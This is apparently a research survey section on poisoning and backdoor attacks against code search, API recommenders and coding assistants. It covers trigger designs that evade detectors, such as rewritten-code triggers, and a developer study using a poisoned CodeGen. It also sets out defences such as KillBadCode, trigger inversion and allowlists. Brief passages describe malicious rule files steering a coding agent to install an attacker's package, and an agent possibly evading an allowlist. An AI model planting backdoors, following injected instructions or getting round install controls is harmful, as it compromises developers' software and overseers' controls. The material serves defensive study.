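5. An accepted suggestion stays in the software and may become training data.

All five are broadly true of code search engines, API recommenders and coding assistants. But several are also true of other systems, so those don't make the risk distinct.

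### A place in a list instead of a label

An attack on code search succeeds if fewer than *k* other snippets score higher than the attacker's. If *s*(*q*, *c*) is the score of snippet *c* for query *q*, and *c′* is the attacker's snippet, the condition is

$$\left|\{c : s(q,c) > s(q,c')\}\right| < k$$

If we replace the snippets with labels and set *k* to 1, we get the condition for making a classifier choose a particular wrong label, so the two goals are mathematically close. One difference is that a classifier's labels are usually fixed, while a search index keeps changing. If the attacker's snippet is in third place and other programmers publish two better matches, it drops to fifth, even if nobody has noticed the attack.

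A more important difference is that a query can have many good answers. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is plainly wrong, but a vulnerable function may do exactly what the developer asked for, with no visible error.

Shop recommenders have the same problem. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, argued for judging an attack by how customers use the system. They asked whether changing the predicted rating of the 500th item on a list matters if the customer reads only the first ten. According to *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, attackers typically try to get an item into the first few recommendations for as many users as possible.

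Attacks on images can also aim to change an item's place in a list. The same survey describes methods that slightly alter product pictures so that a recommender promotes the product. This aim therefore distinguishes attacks on recommenders and search engines from attacks on classifiers, whether the input is code or images.

### Edits that have to run

Attacks on image classifiers usually limit how far each pixel can change. On a scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 8 means that a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The limit is a rough way to ensure that people still see the same picture.

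Words can't be changed in steps as small as those possible with pixels. An attacker on a text classifier might replace "good" with "fine", and a person has to judge whether the sentence still means the same. Code shares this difficulty because variable names can't be changed in small steps either.

Code differs from images and ordinary text because a computer runs it. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that code has a more precise meaning than natural language, so a small mistake can make a program fail. This makes some adversarial edits harder, since one misplaced bracket can stop a program that a person would still understand.

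But running the code also gives the attacker more freedom. An attacker can replace half of a file with new names and comments without affecting its behaviour, but few people would accept that half of an essay could change without altering its meaning. Researchers can also partly check that a program's behaviour is unchanged by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results, which they can't do with text.

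Not every attack requires the edited code to work. The files that Schuster and colleagues used to poison code completion only had to follow Python's grammar. An attacker who plants a vulnerable function wants it to behave differently from the safe version, but only on unusual inputs. For instance, the unsafe function for downloading log files behaves differently only when somebody asks for a file outside the log folder.

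### Who can add to the training data

Criminals already take advantage of GitHub's openness. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported on a wave of malicious code that GitHub had apparently removed by the afternoon of 3 August 2022. It also mentioned a way of creating fake developer accounts, which the security company Checkmarx had described the month before. The code was presumably meant to run on people's computers, not to train a model, but a company that collected it before its removal could have trained on it.

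How open training data is to outsiders depends on where the operator gets it, whatever kind of data it is. The public web is as open as public code repositories, and companies collect text and images from it on a huge scale. The experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor used language models trained on general text. An image classifier trained on one hospital's scans is harder for an outsider to reach, as is a code model trained only on a company's own repositories.

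Shop recommenders may be even more exposed than code models. The operator of a code model can leave out unknown projects, but a shop has to learn from its customers, including the new ones who arrive every day. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* describes an attack that uses only one fake user.

Code gives defenders an advantage that ratings don't, because an operator can compile it, run its tests and scan it for known flaws before training on it.

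### Fake customers and web spam

An attacker who uses an adversarial example to fool an image classifier usually alters the picture that the classifier will examine. In code search, the developer types the query, so the attacker, like a web spammer, has to prepare an item in advance without knowing the exact words.

Attacks on API and library recommenders are even more like fake-profile attacks, also called shilling attacks, on online shops. An attacker creates fake customer accounts that rate ordinary items plausibly and give one chosen item a very high or very low rating. Lam and Riedl call promoting an item "pushing" it and demoting an item "nuking" it.

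The fake customers need enough ratings in common with real ones, because practical systems reduce the similarity between two people who have rated few of the same items. Suppose a system multiplies similarity by *n*/50 when two customers share *n* ratings, for *n* up to 50. A fake customer who shares five ratings with a real one then counts a tenth as much as one who shares 50. Lam and Riedl therefore added between 25 and 100 fake users and had each one rate every film in the system. In Nguyen and colleagues' attack on library recommenders, the popular libraries listed in each fake project similarly gave it enough in common with real projects.

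Lam and Riedl expected items with few ratings to be easier to manipulate. Code models have a similar weakness, since a few fake projects can supply most of the examples for a rare library. Lam and Riedl also noted that an attacker may want to reach only certain customers, because recommending a heavy metal album to a lover of classical music could arouse suspicion. The attack that made a code completer insecure for only one project was likewise less likely to arouse suspicion.

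By 2004, Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and some eBay users were buying good feedback. The fields of recommenders and code models are still moving closer together. *AlignPoison* (2026) studies poisoning attacks on generative recommenders, which write out a recommendation piece by piece, much as a code completer writes a function call. The attack requires query access to the system, and the experiments used public datasets.

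Code suggested by a poisoned tool may run inside a developer's product for years, but only if the developer keeps it, whereas a disappointing film recommendation wastes an evening.

### What developers did with poisoned suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey and a separate laboratory experiment. Almost 90% of the 238 survey respondents were students, though 83.2% of all respondents had worked as paid programmers. The survey distinguished code completion, which continues what the programmer has typed, from code generation, which writes code from a description in English.

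About half of the respondents (50.8%) said they trusted code completion always or often, compared with 12.2% for code generation. Many gave accuracy as their reason, and only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust. When the team showed them two insecure pieces of code, 8.4% found the flaws in both. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

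The trust in completion may partly be trust in older tools. The most popular tool in the survey was IntelliSense, a standard editor feature that mostly lists the names a programmer can use at a given point. An attacker can't poison such a list through training data.

For the experiment, Oh and colleagues recruited 30 professional developers, with an average of ten years' experience, from three companies. Ten used a poisoned completion tool, ten used a poisoned generation tool and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked mainly in cybersecurity. The team didn't tell the participants that the tools were poisoned.

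Each participant had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's internet address by running a system command, all in Python. Both tools used a 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model that the team had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle. The triggers were terms that people would naturally type during the tasks, such as `AES.new`.

The poisoned model suggested a fixed encryption key, the weak ECB mode, and unsafe ways of querying the database and running the system command. The table shows how many participants' programs had each flaw, and how many had it because the participant accepted the tool's suggestion:

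| Flaw | Completion: all flawed | Completion: from the tool | Generation: all flawed | Generation: from the tool | No tool: all flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80% | 40% | 100% | 90% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| Database injection | 80% | 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System command injection | 50% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 20% |

Across the four rows, the generation group accepted the poisoned code in 33 of 40 cases and the completion group in 13 of 40. The survey answers about trust might suggest the opposite, although the two studies involved different people.

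The difference came mostly from how people worked. Most of the completion group began by searching the web. When they pasted in a whole example, the tool had nothing to complete, and when they typed one out, they already knew what they wanted to write. Most of the generation group asked the tool for a first version, skimmed it and checked that it worked.

Code completion was most dangerous when developers ran into errors. One security specialist had chosen a safe encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error he accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, which is insecure. The specialists did no better overall than the other developers, and none of the eight who had a poisoned tool used a secure key.

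No group in the experiment used an unpoisoned tool, so the results combine the effect of the poisoning with the effect of relying on an assistant. The database task shows the problem, since 90% of the programs written without any tool were vulnerable, the same share as with the poisoned generator. Excluding that task, the flaw rates were 83% for generation, 53% for completion and 25% for no tool. The groups still differ widely, but some of the difference might remain with a clean model.

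The count for system commands may also be slightly too low. One participant in the generation group wrote a program that rejected two special characters but passed everything else to the system shell, where other characters can also start a second command. Oh and colleagues counted this program as secure.

### Review, tests and scanners

The experiment ended when participants handed in their programs, so it shows that the flaws got past the people who wrote the code, but not that they would have reached a company's customers. Oh and colleagues mention code review, automatic scanning and fuzzing (running a program on many unusual inputs) as later checks, but didn't test them.

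Ordinary tests would probably have missed the flaws. All the programs except one participant's encryption program passed the team's functional tests. ECB mode encrypts and decrypts correctly, so a test that checks only whether the original message comes back will pass.

A scanner would have a better chance of catching them, since all four flaws are well known. TrojanPuzzle hides part of the insecure call from someone who scans the training data, but the developer's finished program has to contain the whole call. A company can look for the flaw there, even if it doesn't know that anyone poisoned the model. There is no time for this check when a machine acts immediately on an image classifier's wrong label, or when a coding agent runs a program as soon as it has written it.

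Human review is harder to rely on. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to open a secure connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail data with permission. The developers knew the team would judge the security of their code.

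An unpoisoned Copilot helped participants write working programs but did not significantly improve security. Only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, and many didn't realize that their code was insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 engineers, likewise found that assistants write plausible code that omits security measures unless someone asks for them. Reviewers may be more careful than the people who write the code, but these results give little reason to assume so.

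Retraining the model on clean data doesn't remove a flaw that has already reached a developer's program. The program stays vulnerable until someone fixes it. Other systems can also cause lasting harm. For example, a bank may refuse a loan because of a wrong label, or a company may print a bad translation in a thousand manuals. But the flawed code runs again each time someone uses the program, and other programs may come to depend on it.

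### Can a planted flaw return to the training data?

In the OAuthLib example, the flaw could return to the training data if the developer published the program and an operator collected it. Both steps happen with ordinary insecure code. Mousavi and colleagues cite a study that found security weaknesses in about 30% of AI-written snippets in GitHub projects, and models still learn from public repositories. But this evidence doesn't show a planted flaw passing from a model into a program and then into another model's training data.

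Such a return wouldn't necessarily strengthen the attack. Suppose 900 honest files and 100 poisoned ones all make a certain choice, and only the poisoned ones make it insecurely, so 10% are insecure. Developers who trusted the poisoned model then publish another 40 insecure files. If other programmers publish 450 safe ones over the same period, the insecure share falls to 140 out of 1,490, or 9.4%. If they publish only 200, it rises to 11.3%. The share grows only if the new files are insecure more often than the old ones. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* also says that new data may dilute poison over time, and that researchers have mostly studied the immediate effects.

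The returning files could still help the attacker because they may get past a filter that removes files from accounts with no reputation. The original 100 may come from new accounts, which an operator can filter out this way, but the 40 returning files come from real programmers, some with popular projects.

Shop recommenders have a similar feedback loop. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people's ratings moved towards the predictions a recommender showed them, even when those predictions had been manipulated. Customers influenced by an attack may therefore give ratings that mislead other customers.

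### Programs that label code

Malware and vulnerability detectors work with code but output labels, and attacks on them follow the same pattern as attacks on image classifiers. Working with code is therefore not enough on its own to make the risk different.

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector for malicious Python packages. It counts features such as the use of 215 security-sensitive functions. To evade it, the attacker edits a package over several rounds, using the detector's confidence that the package is malicious to find edits that lower that confidence. When set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless packages, the detector caught 95% of the malicious ones before such edits and 24% afterwards.

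An attacker trying to get a malicious package past a detector writes the input and wants it labeled "harmless". The attacker doesn't have to guess a developer's query or move a result up a ranked list. The task is the same as altering a picture to get it past an image filter, except that the edited package must still do its damage when it runs.

The edits also disguised API calls by writing them in less common forms, so API names are less reliable evidence than they appear to be in attacks that change only variable names.

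Montaruli and colleagues explain that they couldn't use the gradient methods common in image research because their detector relied on decision trees, which have no gradient to follow. They mention the same kind of obstacle for detectors of phishing pages and website attacks. The obstacle comes from the detector's design rather than from code itself, since other researchers have used gradients to evade neural vulnerability detectors.

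### Which differences are of kind

The table compares the usual attack on each type of system:

| | Image or text classifier | Shop recommender | Malware or vulnerability detector | Code search, API recommender or coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A high place in the list | The label "harmless" | A high place or an accepted suggestion |
| Who provides the input in use | Attacker | Customer | Attacker | Developer |
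| What the altered material must preserve | The meaning people see | A resemblance to real customers | The program's behaviour | Usually code that appears to work |
| Can outsiders add training data? | Depends on the source | Yes | Depends on the source | Depends on the source |
| What can remain afterwards | A decision based on the label | A purchase or a biased rating | A flawed or malicious program that passed the check | Harmful code in the developer's own program |

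Code recommenders differ in kind from classifiers in the attacker's goal and the source of the input. These differences aren't specific to code, since shop recommenders and web search engines differ from classifiers in the same ways, while code detectors belong with the classifiers. For most questions about how to promote an item or detect such promotion, research on fake customers and web spam is a better guide than research on altered photographs.

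Code models differ only in degree from image and text classifiers in how open their training data is, and with web-scale models there may be no difference. They also differ only in degree in how much harmful output returns to the training data. Planted code could return this way, but nobody has measured whether it does.

The only difference in kind that comes from code itself is that code runs. This limits the edits an attacker can make, and it means that an accepted suggestion can act with the permissions of the program that contains it. Code search engines, API recommenders and coding assistants also have the weaknesses of a recommender, so an outsider can promote an item to a stranger and have it run inside the stranger's software.

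## Detecting and limiting the attacks

An operator can defend against these attacks at five points, from collecting the training data to installing a package. The defences at each point rely on an assumption about the attack that the attacker can try to violate.

| Where the defence acts | Typical defence | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Find and delete poisoned files | Poisoned files differ measurably from honest ones |
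| Trained model | Find the trigger and retrain the model to ignore it | The search finds the trigger that the attacker uses |
| Search index | Accept code only from known sources | The attacker can't publish through a known source |
| Suggestion | Scan and test the code | The scanner or test covers this kind of flaw |
| Installation | Allow only approved packages, or delay new ones | Somebody judges the package correctly in time |

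### Comparing the model's internal vectors

Activation clustering and spectral signatures come from research on image models. In both methods, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, then runs each training example through it and records the example's internal vector representation. A backdoored model's output should depend on the trigger for poisoned examples and on the content for clean ones, so their vectors should differ.

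Activation clustering uses k-means to sort the vectors into two groups. K-means starts with two centres, assigns each vector to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. For example, it splits the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 into a group of four and a group containing only the 9. If one group is small enough, the defender treats it as poisoned.

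Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the vectors vary most. If *h_i* is the vector of example *i*, *h̄* the average vector and *v* a vector of length 1 in that direction, the example's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \left((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

Suppose ten clean functions all have the vector (0, 0) and a poisoned one has (11, 0). The average is (1, 0) and the vectors vary only horizontally, so each clean function scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 100. The defender deletes the functions with the highest scores. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapted this method to code and was, by its own account, the first study of backdoor attacks and defences for neural models of code.

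Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures worked on code search in the BADCODE experiments. Sun and colleagues tested each one 16 times, across two models, two target words and four kinds of trigger. Activation clustering found at most 32.76% of the poisoned functions and spectral signatures at most 8.50%, both for the older attack, which inserts logging code. For BADCODE's name fragments, the best results were 16.61% and 7.98%.

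The false positives show that both methods did little to separate poisoned functions from clean ones. In its best test, activation clustering also flagged 35.49% of the clean functions. In all 16 tests, it flagged a smaller share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones, so deleting the same number of functions at random would have removed more poisoned functions. Spectral signatures flagged 7% to 10% of the clean functions and beat random deletion in only four tests, by at most about one percentage point.

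Poisoned code may not stand out, because clean code varies so much. A function that reads a spreadsheet has little in common with one that draws a window, while `total` and `total_rb` differ by only a few characters. If five of the ten clean functions have the vector (0, 20) and the other five have (0, −20), the vectors vary most in the vertical direction. Each clean function then scores 400 and the poisoned one, still at (11, 0), scores 0, so the defender would delete the clean functions first.

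Results also vary widely between tasks. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on four tasks. When the trigger was the same kind of name fragment in both tasks, the method found 98.61% of the poisoned samples for code repair and none for clone detection. Three of the paper's five code search results match the earlier BADCODE figures to two decimal places, so they are probably the same measurements and not independent support for the BADCODE tests.

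### Looking for tokens that don't fit

The main subject of that paper is a different detector, KillBadCode, which relies on code being repetitive. For example, after `for i in`, the token `range` is much more likely than `rb`. The defender trains a very simple language model on about 2,000 clean functions to predict each token from the three before it. The model's cross-entropy, which measures how poorly it predicts a piece of code, should rise when an attacker inserts something unusual.

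KillBadCode deletes each token in turn and measures how much less surprising the function becomes. If *e*(*s*) is the cross-entropy of function *s*, and *s*∖*t* is the same function without token *t*, the token's total score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_s \max\{0,\; e(s) - e(s \setminus t)\}$$

If deleting `rb` lowers the cross-entropy by 0.1 in each of 100 functions, and deleting `hex` lowers it by 0.5 in each of three, then `rb` scores 10 over the whole collection and `hex` scores only 1.5, even though `hex` looks more suspicious within a single function. KillBadCode deletes every function that contains any of the ten highest-scoring tokens.

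Sun and colleagues tested their detection method on five ways of poisoning data for each of four tasks, with 1% of the training samples poisoned. It found every poisoned sample in all 20 tests. The abstract gives an average false positive rate of 8.30%, although the individual results average about 7% and range from 0.53% to 23.43%. On code search, the rate was 1.11% for BADCODE with a single fragment. Cleaning the code search data took 43 minutes, compared with almost eight hours for each of the older methods, and moved the attackers' snippets down the search results, from an average rank of about 5% to about 55%.

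Recall depends on how the defender splits code into tokens. Switching to CodeBERT's tokenizer, which cuts code into larger pieces, reduced average recall on vulnerability detection from 100% to 8.37%.

The team also tried two attacks with more natural-looking triggers, and KillBadCode still found about 95% of the poisoned samples on average. A very common word such as `get`, which appears in 61.48% of the Python functions, disrupts the code even less, but it makes a poor trigger because the training data already pairs it with too many different descriptions.

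KillBadCode isn't suitable for triggers in comments, so an operator would need another defence against the COVERT attack, which hides the whole poisoned example in a docstring. KillBadCode also always picks ten tokens, so it would delete some clean functions even from an unpoisoned collection.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an operator scans a million files, of which 0.1% are poisoned, with a detector that has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 900 of the 1,000 poisoned files and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. The share of flagged files that are poisoned is

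$$\frac{900}{900 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.8\%$$

A person checking the flagged files would have to read about 56 to find each poisoned one, which might look harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to KillBadCode, which reports 96.42% precision, 100% recall and a 3.81% false positive rate on one poisoned vulnerability dataset. These figures are consistent if about half of the samples are poisoned. At the stated poisoning rate of 1%, with the same recall and false positive rate, only about 21% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

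False alarms matter less if the operator deletes every flagged file. In the example, that would remove about 5% of the collection, a loss many operators could accept. But 100 poisoned files would remain, and an attacker who needed 250 to get through, as in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, might publish 2,500. False alarms do more harm for rare libraries, where deleting a few honest examples may remove most of what the model could learn.

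### Triggers made by rewriting code

A detector that finds inserted fragments may miss a trigger that adds nothing unusual. C programmers usually write `i++` to add one to a counter, but `i = i + 1` does the same when each is a statement on its own. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), Ye, Li and colleagues used such rewrites as triggers.

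The researchers listed 25 ways of writing names, variables, loops and arrays, and counted how often each occurs in a large public collection of code. They kept those found in fewer than 10% of files, since a model learns a backdoor more easily if clean code rarely contains the trigger. They then trained models briefly to see which patterns the models learned fastest. When they poisoned 5% of the data, the attack on CodeBERT succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of the four main tasks, which did not include code search.

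The team then poisoned 10% of the data for two other models and tried four detectors: activation clustering, spectral signatures, and two newer methods that also examine a model's internal vectors. The table gives averages over the four:

| Trigger | CodeT5: poison found | StarCoder: poison found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized names | 66.30% | 58.43% |
| Name fragment | 64.40% | 53.82% |
| Unused code | 52.11% | 62.01% |
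| Rewritten code | 18.39% | 21.14% |

On CodeT5, activation clustering found 99.20% of the name fragments but only 16.07% of the rewritten examples. In the second case it also flagged 23.20% of the clean code, so it again did worse than random deletion. A high score on name fragments therefore doesn't show that a detector can find poisoning in general.

People also had trouble spotting triggers made of rewritten code. Twenty participants with computer science backgrounds, in two groups, judged sets of 50 examples, about a quarter of which contained a trigger. The groups' F1 scores were 0.84 and 0.92 when the trigger was unused code, but 0.39 and 0.48 when it was rewritten code.

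An operator could instead rewrite all training code in one style to remove a trigger without finding it. In one test, the trigger was a loop with its stopping condition moved inside. Converting every loop to a third form cut the attack's success from 89.09% to 7.15%. Replacing `for` loops with `while` loops made almost no difference, and converting loops to the attacker's form raised success to 99.23% because it added the trigger to clean code too. The operator therefore has to standardize the right feature without knowing which one the attacker chose.

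Asking a language model to rewrite the code is more flexible. Across ten models, this disrupted inserted triggers about 97% of the time, but rewritten triggers only 63.45%. Rewriting millions of files would also be expensive, and the operator would have to check that the new code still worked.

Ye and colleagues didn't test KillBadCode. It would probably work poorly against some of these triggers, because a rewritten loop can consist entirely of common tokens in an unusual order. If it flagged `for` or the semicolon as a trigger, deleting every function that contains that token would leave very little C code to train on.

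### Backdoors that nobody planted

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data but can search the model for triggers. The method, called trigger inversion, looks for one fragment that pushes the model towards a chosen answer on many clean programs:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(f(x_i \oplus t), y_{bad})$$

Here *x_i* ⊕ *t* is program *i* with fragment *t* in one of its names. The calculation is similar to the one for an adversarial example, except that the same fragment has to work on all the programs.

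In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this search to models trained normally on clean data and found working triggers in every one. In code search, these "natural backdoors" moved snippets from the middle of the results to average ranks between 23.59% and 31.56%.

In one example, an unpoisoned model ranked an insecure function with a hard-coded secret key sixth for the query "Read credentials from file". Renaming the function's variable `path` to `filename` moved it to second place. Honest programmers often use `filename` in functions described with the word "file", and the model had learned to rely on that association.

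Finding a trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Its strength is a clue, since the planted triggers in the study worked better than the natural ones, but a planted backdoor can also be weak. When BADCODE poisoned only 1.6% of the training data, the attacker's snippets had an average rank of 31.61%, about the same as with natural triggers. A defender who measured a rank of 30% couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary bias in the data.

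Some natural triggers are less natural than the name suggests. `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` fooled a vulnerability detector, but the word `Choice` never appears in that detector's dataset. This trigger looks more like an adversarial example that works on many programs. Chen and colleagues argue that natural triggers, unlike adversarial examples, rely on associations in the training data. Their evidence is better for code search, where removing `filename` from a longer trigger weakened it from a rank of 30.99% to 40.86%.

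A defender can try to remove the weakness, whatever its cause, by retraining the model on examples that contain the trigger but have the correct answer. In code search, this returned the snippets to average ranks between 46.9% and 49.9%, close to where they started, but the models' mean reciprocal rank fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points out of 100.

But the team tested this repair on triggers it had already found, and it acknowledges that a trigger the search had missed could still work almost as well as before. Its search tool, ScanNBT, finds a wider variety of triggers by restarting with different tokens whenever it stops making progress, but this can't show that it has found them all. ScanNBT also looks only for triggers in names. Existing methods can't reliably reconstruct a trigger made from a rewritten loop, because they change one token at a time and most such changes would break the program.

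### Checking each input

A defender can also look for triggers while the model is in use through occlusion, which means hiding one part of the input at a time and checking how the model's confidence changes. Suppose a vulnerability detector labels a function safe with a probability of 0.98. If hiding most lines one at a time leaves the probability near 0.97, but hiding one unused line lowers it to 0.10, that line may be a trigger.

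In *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023), Hussain, Rabin and Ahmed report that their method, OSEQL, found triggering inputs with almost 100% recall. OSEQL hides lines of code to find any that the model relies on heavily, since it assumes that a backdoored model relies heavily on its trigger. It leaves the final decision to a person because a model can also rely heavily on a line of honest code. For example, hiding a line that checks the length of an input should make a vulnerability detector less confident that the function is safe. Recall doesn't measure how often a person would have to review such cases.

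Input purification changes the suspicious part of the input. CodePurify scores the parts of a program to find a likely trigger, then uses a language model to replace it. When Chen and colleagues tried it on natural backdoors, it lowered the trigger's success rate on a CodeBERT vulnerability detector from 37.7% to 15.4%, and on a UniXcoder detector from 68.1% to 29.1%. UniXcoder's accuracy also fell, from 65.6% to 63.2%. In code search, the triggered snippets still ranked between 33.0% and 38.2% of the way down the list, well above the middle.

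These tests show that a defence can miss a weakness that has the same effect as a backdoor but a different origin. KillBadCode, for example, had no inserted token to find, and it left CodeBERT slightly more vulnerable to the natural trigger, which then worked 43.6% of the time. The tests don't measure how well CodePurify handles planted triggers, which it was designed for.

For code search, operators would have to purify the snippets in the index, since the developer's query contains only the target word. They could do this once, before encoding the snippets, but changing names in unpoisoned code might make it harder to find.

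### Training on altered programs

Adversarial training tries to make a model ignore harmless edits by including them in its training. For each program, the trainer looks for the edited version that causes the largest error and then adjusts the model to answer it correctly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x' \in \Delta(x_i)} J(f_\theta(x'), y_i)$$

The set Δ(*x_i*) contains the edits that the trainer allows. If it contains only new variable names, the model is not trained on rewritten loops or text in disabled code blocks. The defence therefore relies on the attacker using edits similar to those in training.

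The search also takes a lot of computation. Based on the average number of queries the renaming attack MHM uses, attacking each of the 21,854 training programs in a commonly used vulnerability dataset once would take about 35 million queries, and the trainer would have to repeat the search as the model changed. Random renamings take much less computation, but they give the model less training against names chosen to mislead it.

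Another drawback of training models to ignore names is that names often contain useful information. A vulnerability detector can safely learn to ignore them, but a search engine needs them to match functions with queries. A model trained this way might summarize ordinary code as poorly as GPT-4o summarized code without its original names.

Adversarial training doesn't remove poison. If every poisoned example contains a rewritten loop and adversarial training changes only the names in the code, the model can still learn the loop as a trigger. Ye and colleagues recommend training models to treat equivalent programs alike, but they didn't test this as a defence.

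### Knowing where code came from

Some controls work without identifying a trigger. An operator can record who published each file and when, and accept files only from sources it has reason to trust. This can block a poisoned file that looks normal. If someone later exposes an attacker's account, the operator can use these records to find every file from that account, delete them and retrain any model that was trained on them.

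The control fails if an attacker can publish through a trusted source. Ye and colleagues note that an attacker could submit altered code to a popular project, as any outside contributor can. An operator who judges only the project would accept that code, so operators should also record the author of each change. Ye and colleagues recommend checking for unusual authors and submissions, but they didn't measure the effect of this either.

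An operator can also limit how much each contributor can add. In the encryption example, adding 100 poisoned files to 100 honest ones raised the insecure share from 5% to 52.5%. If all the poisoned files came from one account and the operator accepted at most ten examples of the same choice from any account, the insecure share would rise to only 15/110, or 13.6%.

The attacker could get around this limit by opening ten accounts, so its value depends on how hard it is to create accounts that the operator will accept. The limit would also exclude some good code from prolific programmers. The arithmetic shows why the limit could help, but not that it works on a real collection.

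Source controls are especially important for a search index because most of the detectors above look for a repeated trigger, and a single planted function can work without one. Limiting each contributor to one of the results given to a language model would stop one account from supplying all of them. One bad example could still be enough to mislead the model, so the operator should also scan functions for known flaws before indexing them.

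### Checking the suggestion

A scanner can check a suggestion for weak encryption or an unsafe database query, whether the flaw came from an attacker or from ordinary bad code. The evidence that scanning catches poisoned suggestions is indirect. A Semgrep rule found the training files poisoned by Schuster's method, and it should also recognize the same insecure call in a finished program. Some attackers design their code to get past scanners, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a suggestion is safe.

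Ordinary functional tests miss flaws such as the weak ECB mode. A security test would have to encrypt a message with repeated blocks and check that the ciphertext does not repeat, or request a file outside the permitted folder and check that the program denies access. The tester has to think of the attack before writing such a test.

A scanner that runs after the model has written the code also doesn't depend on the model following security advice, as CodeGuarder does.

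### Restricting installation

A package allowlist is a list of packages that a developer or coding agent may install. If the computer enforces the list, an agent that follows a malicious recommendation can write the attacker's package name but can't install the package. Enforcing an allowlist is safer than checking only whether a package exists.

In tests of malicious rule files, Claude Code went back to numpy in 33 of its numpy tasks after finding that the attacker's package wasn't installed. A strict allowlist might have had the same effect in the 27 tasks where the attack succeeded. But the researchers didn't test an allowlist, and an agent with enough permissions might look for a way around one.

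Someone also has to decide which packages belong on the list. A reviewer might have approved the bait packages in the PromptMink campaign because the hostile code was in their dependencies. The list therefore has to include every dependency, and it should specify safe versions.

An installation delay blocks new releases for a set time, in the hope that someone will discover a malicious one before it can be installed. A one-day delay would give npm enough time to remove typical search spam, which took about 2.5 hours, but would not have helped on Docker Hub, where such packages stayed online for years. Hidden malicious code may be harder to recognize than spam, so npm may take longer to remove it.

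PromptMink's bait was already old, so a delay applied only to the bait would have missed the renamed hostile package behind it. A delay applied to every dependency would have started again with the new package. However, delays also hold back urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to approve those sooner.
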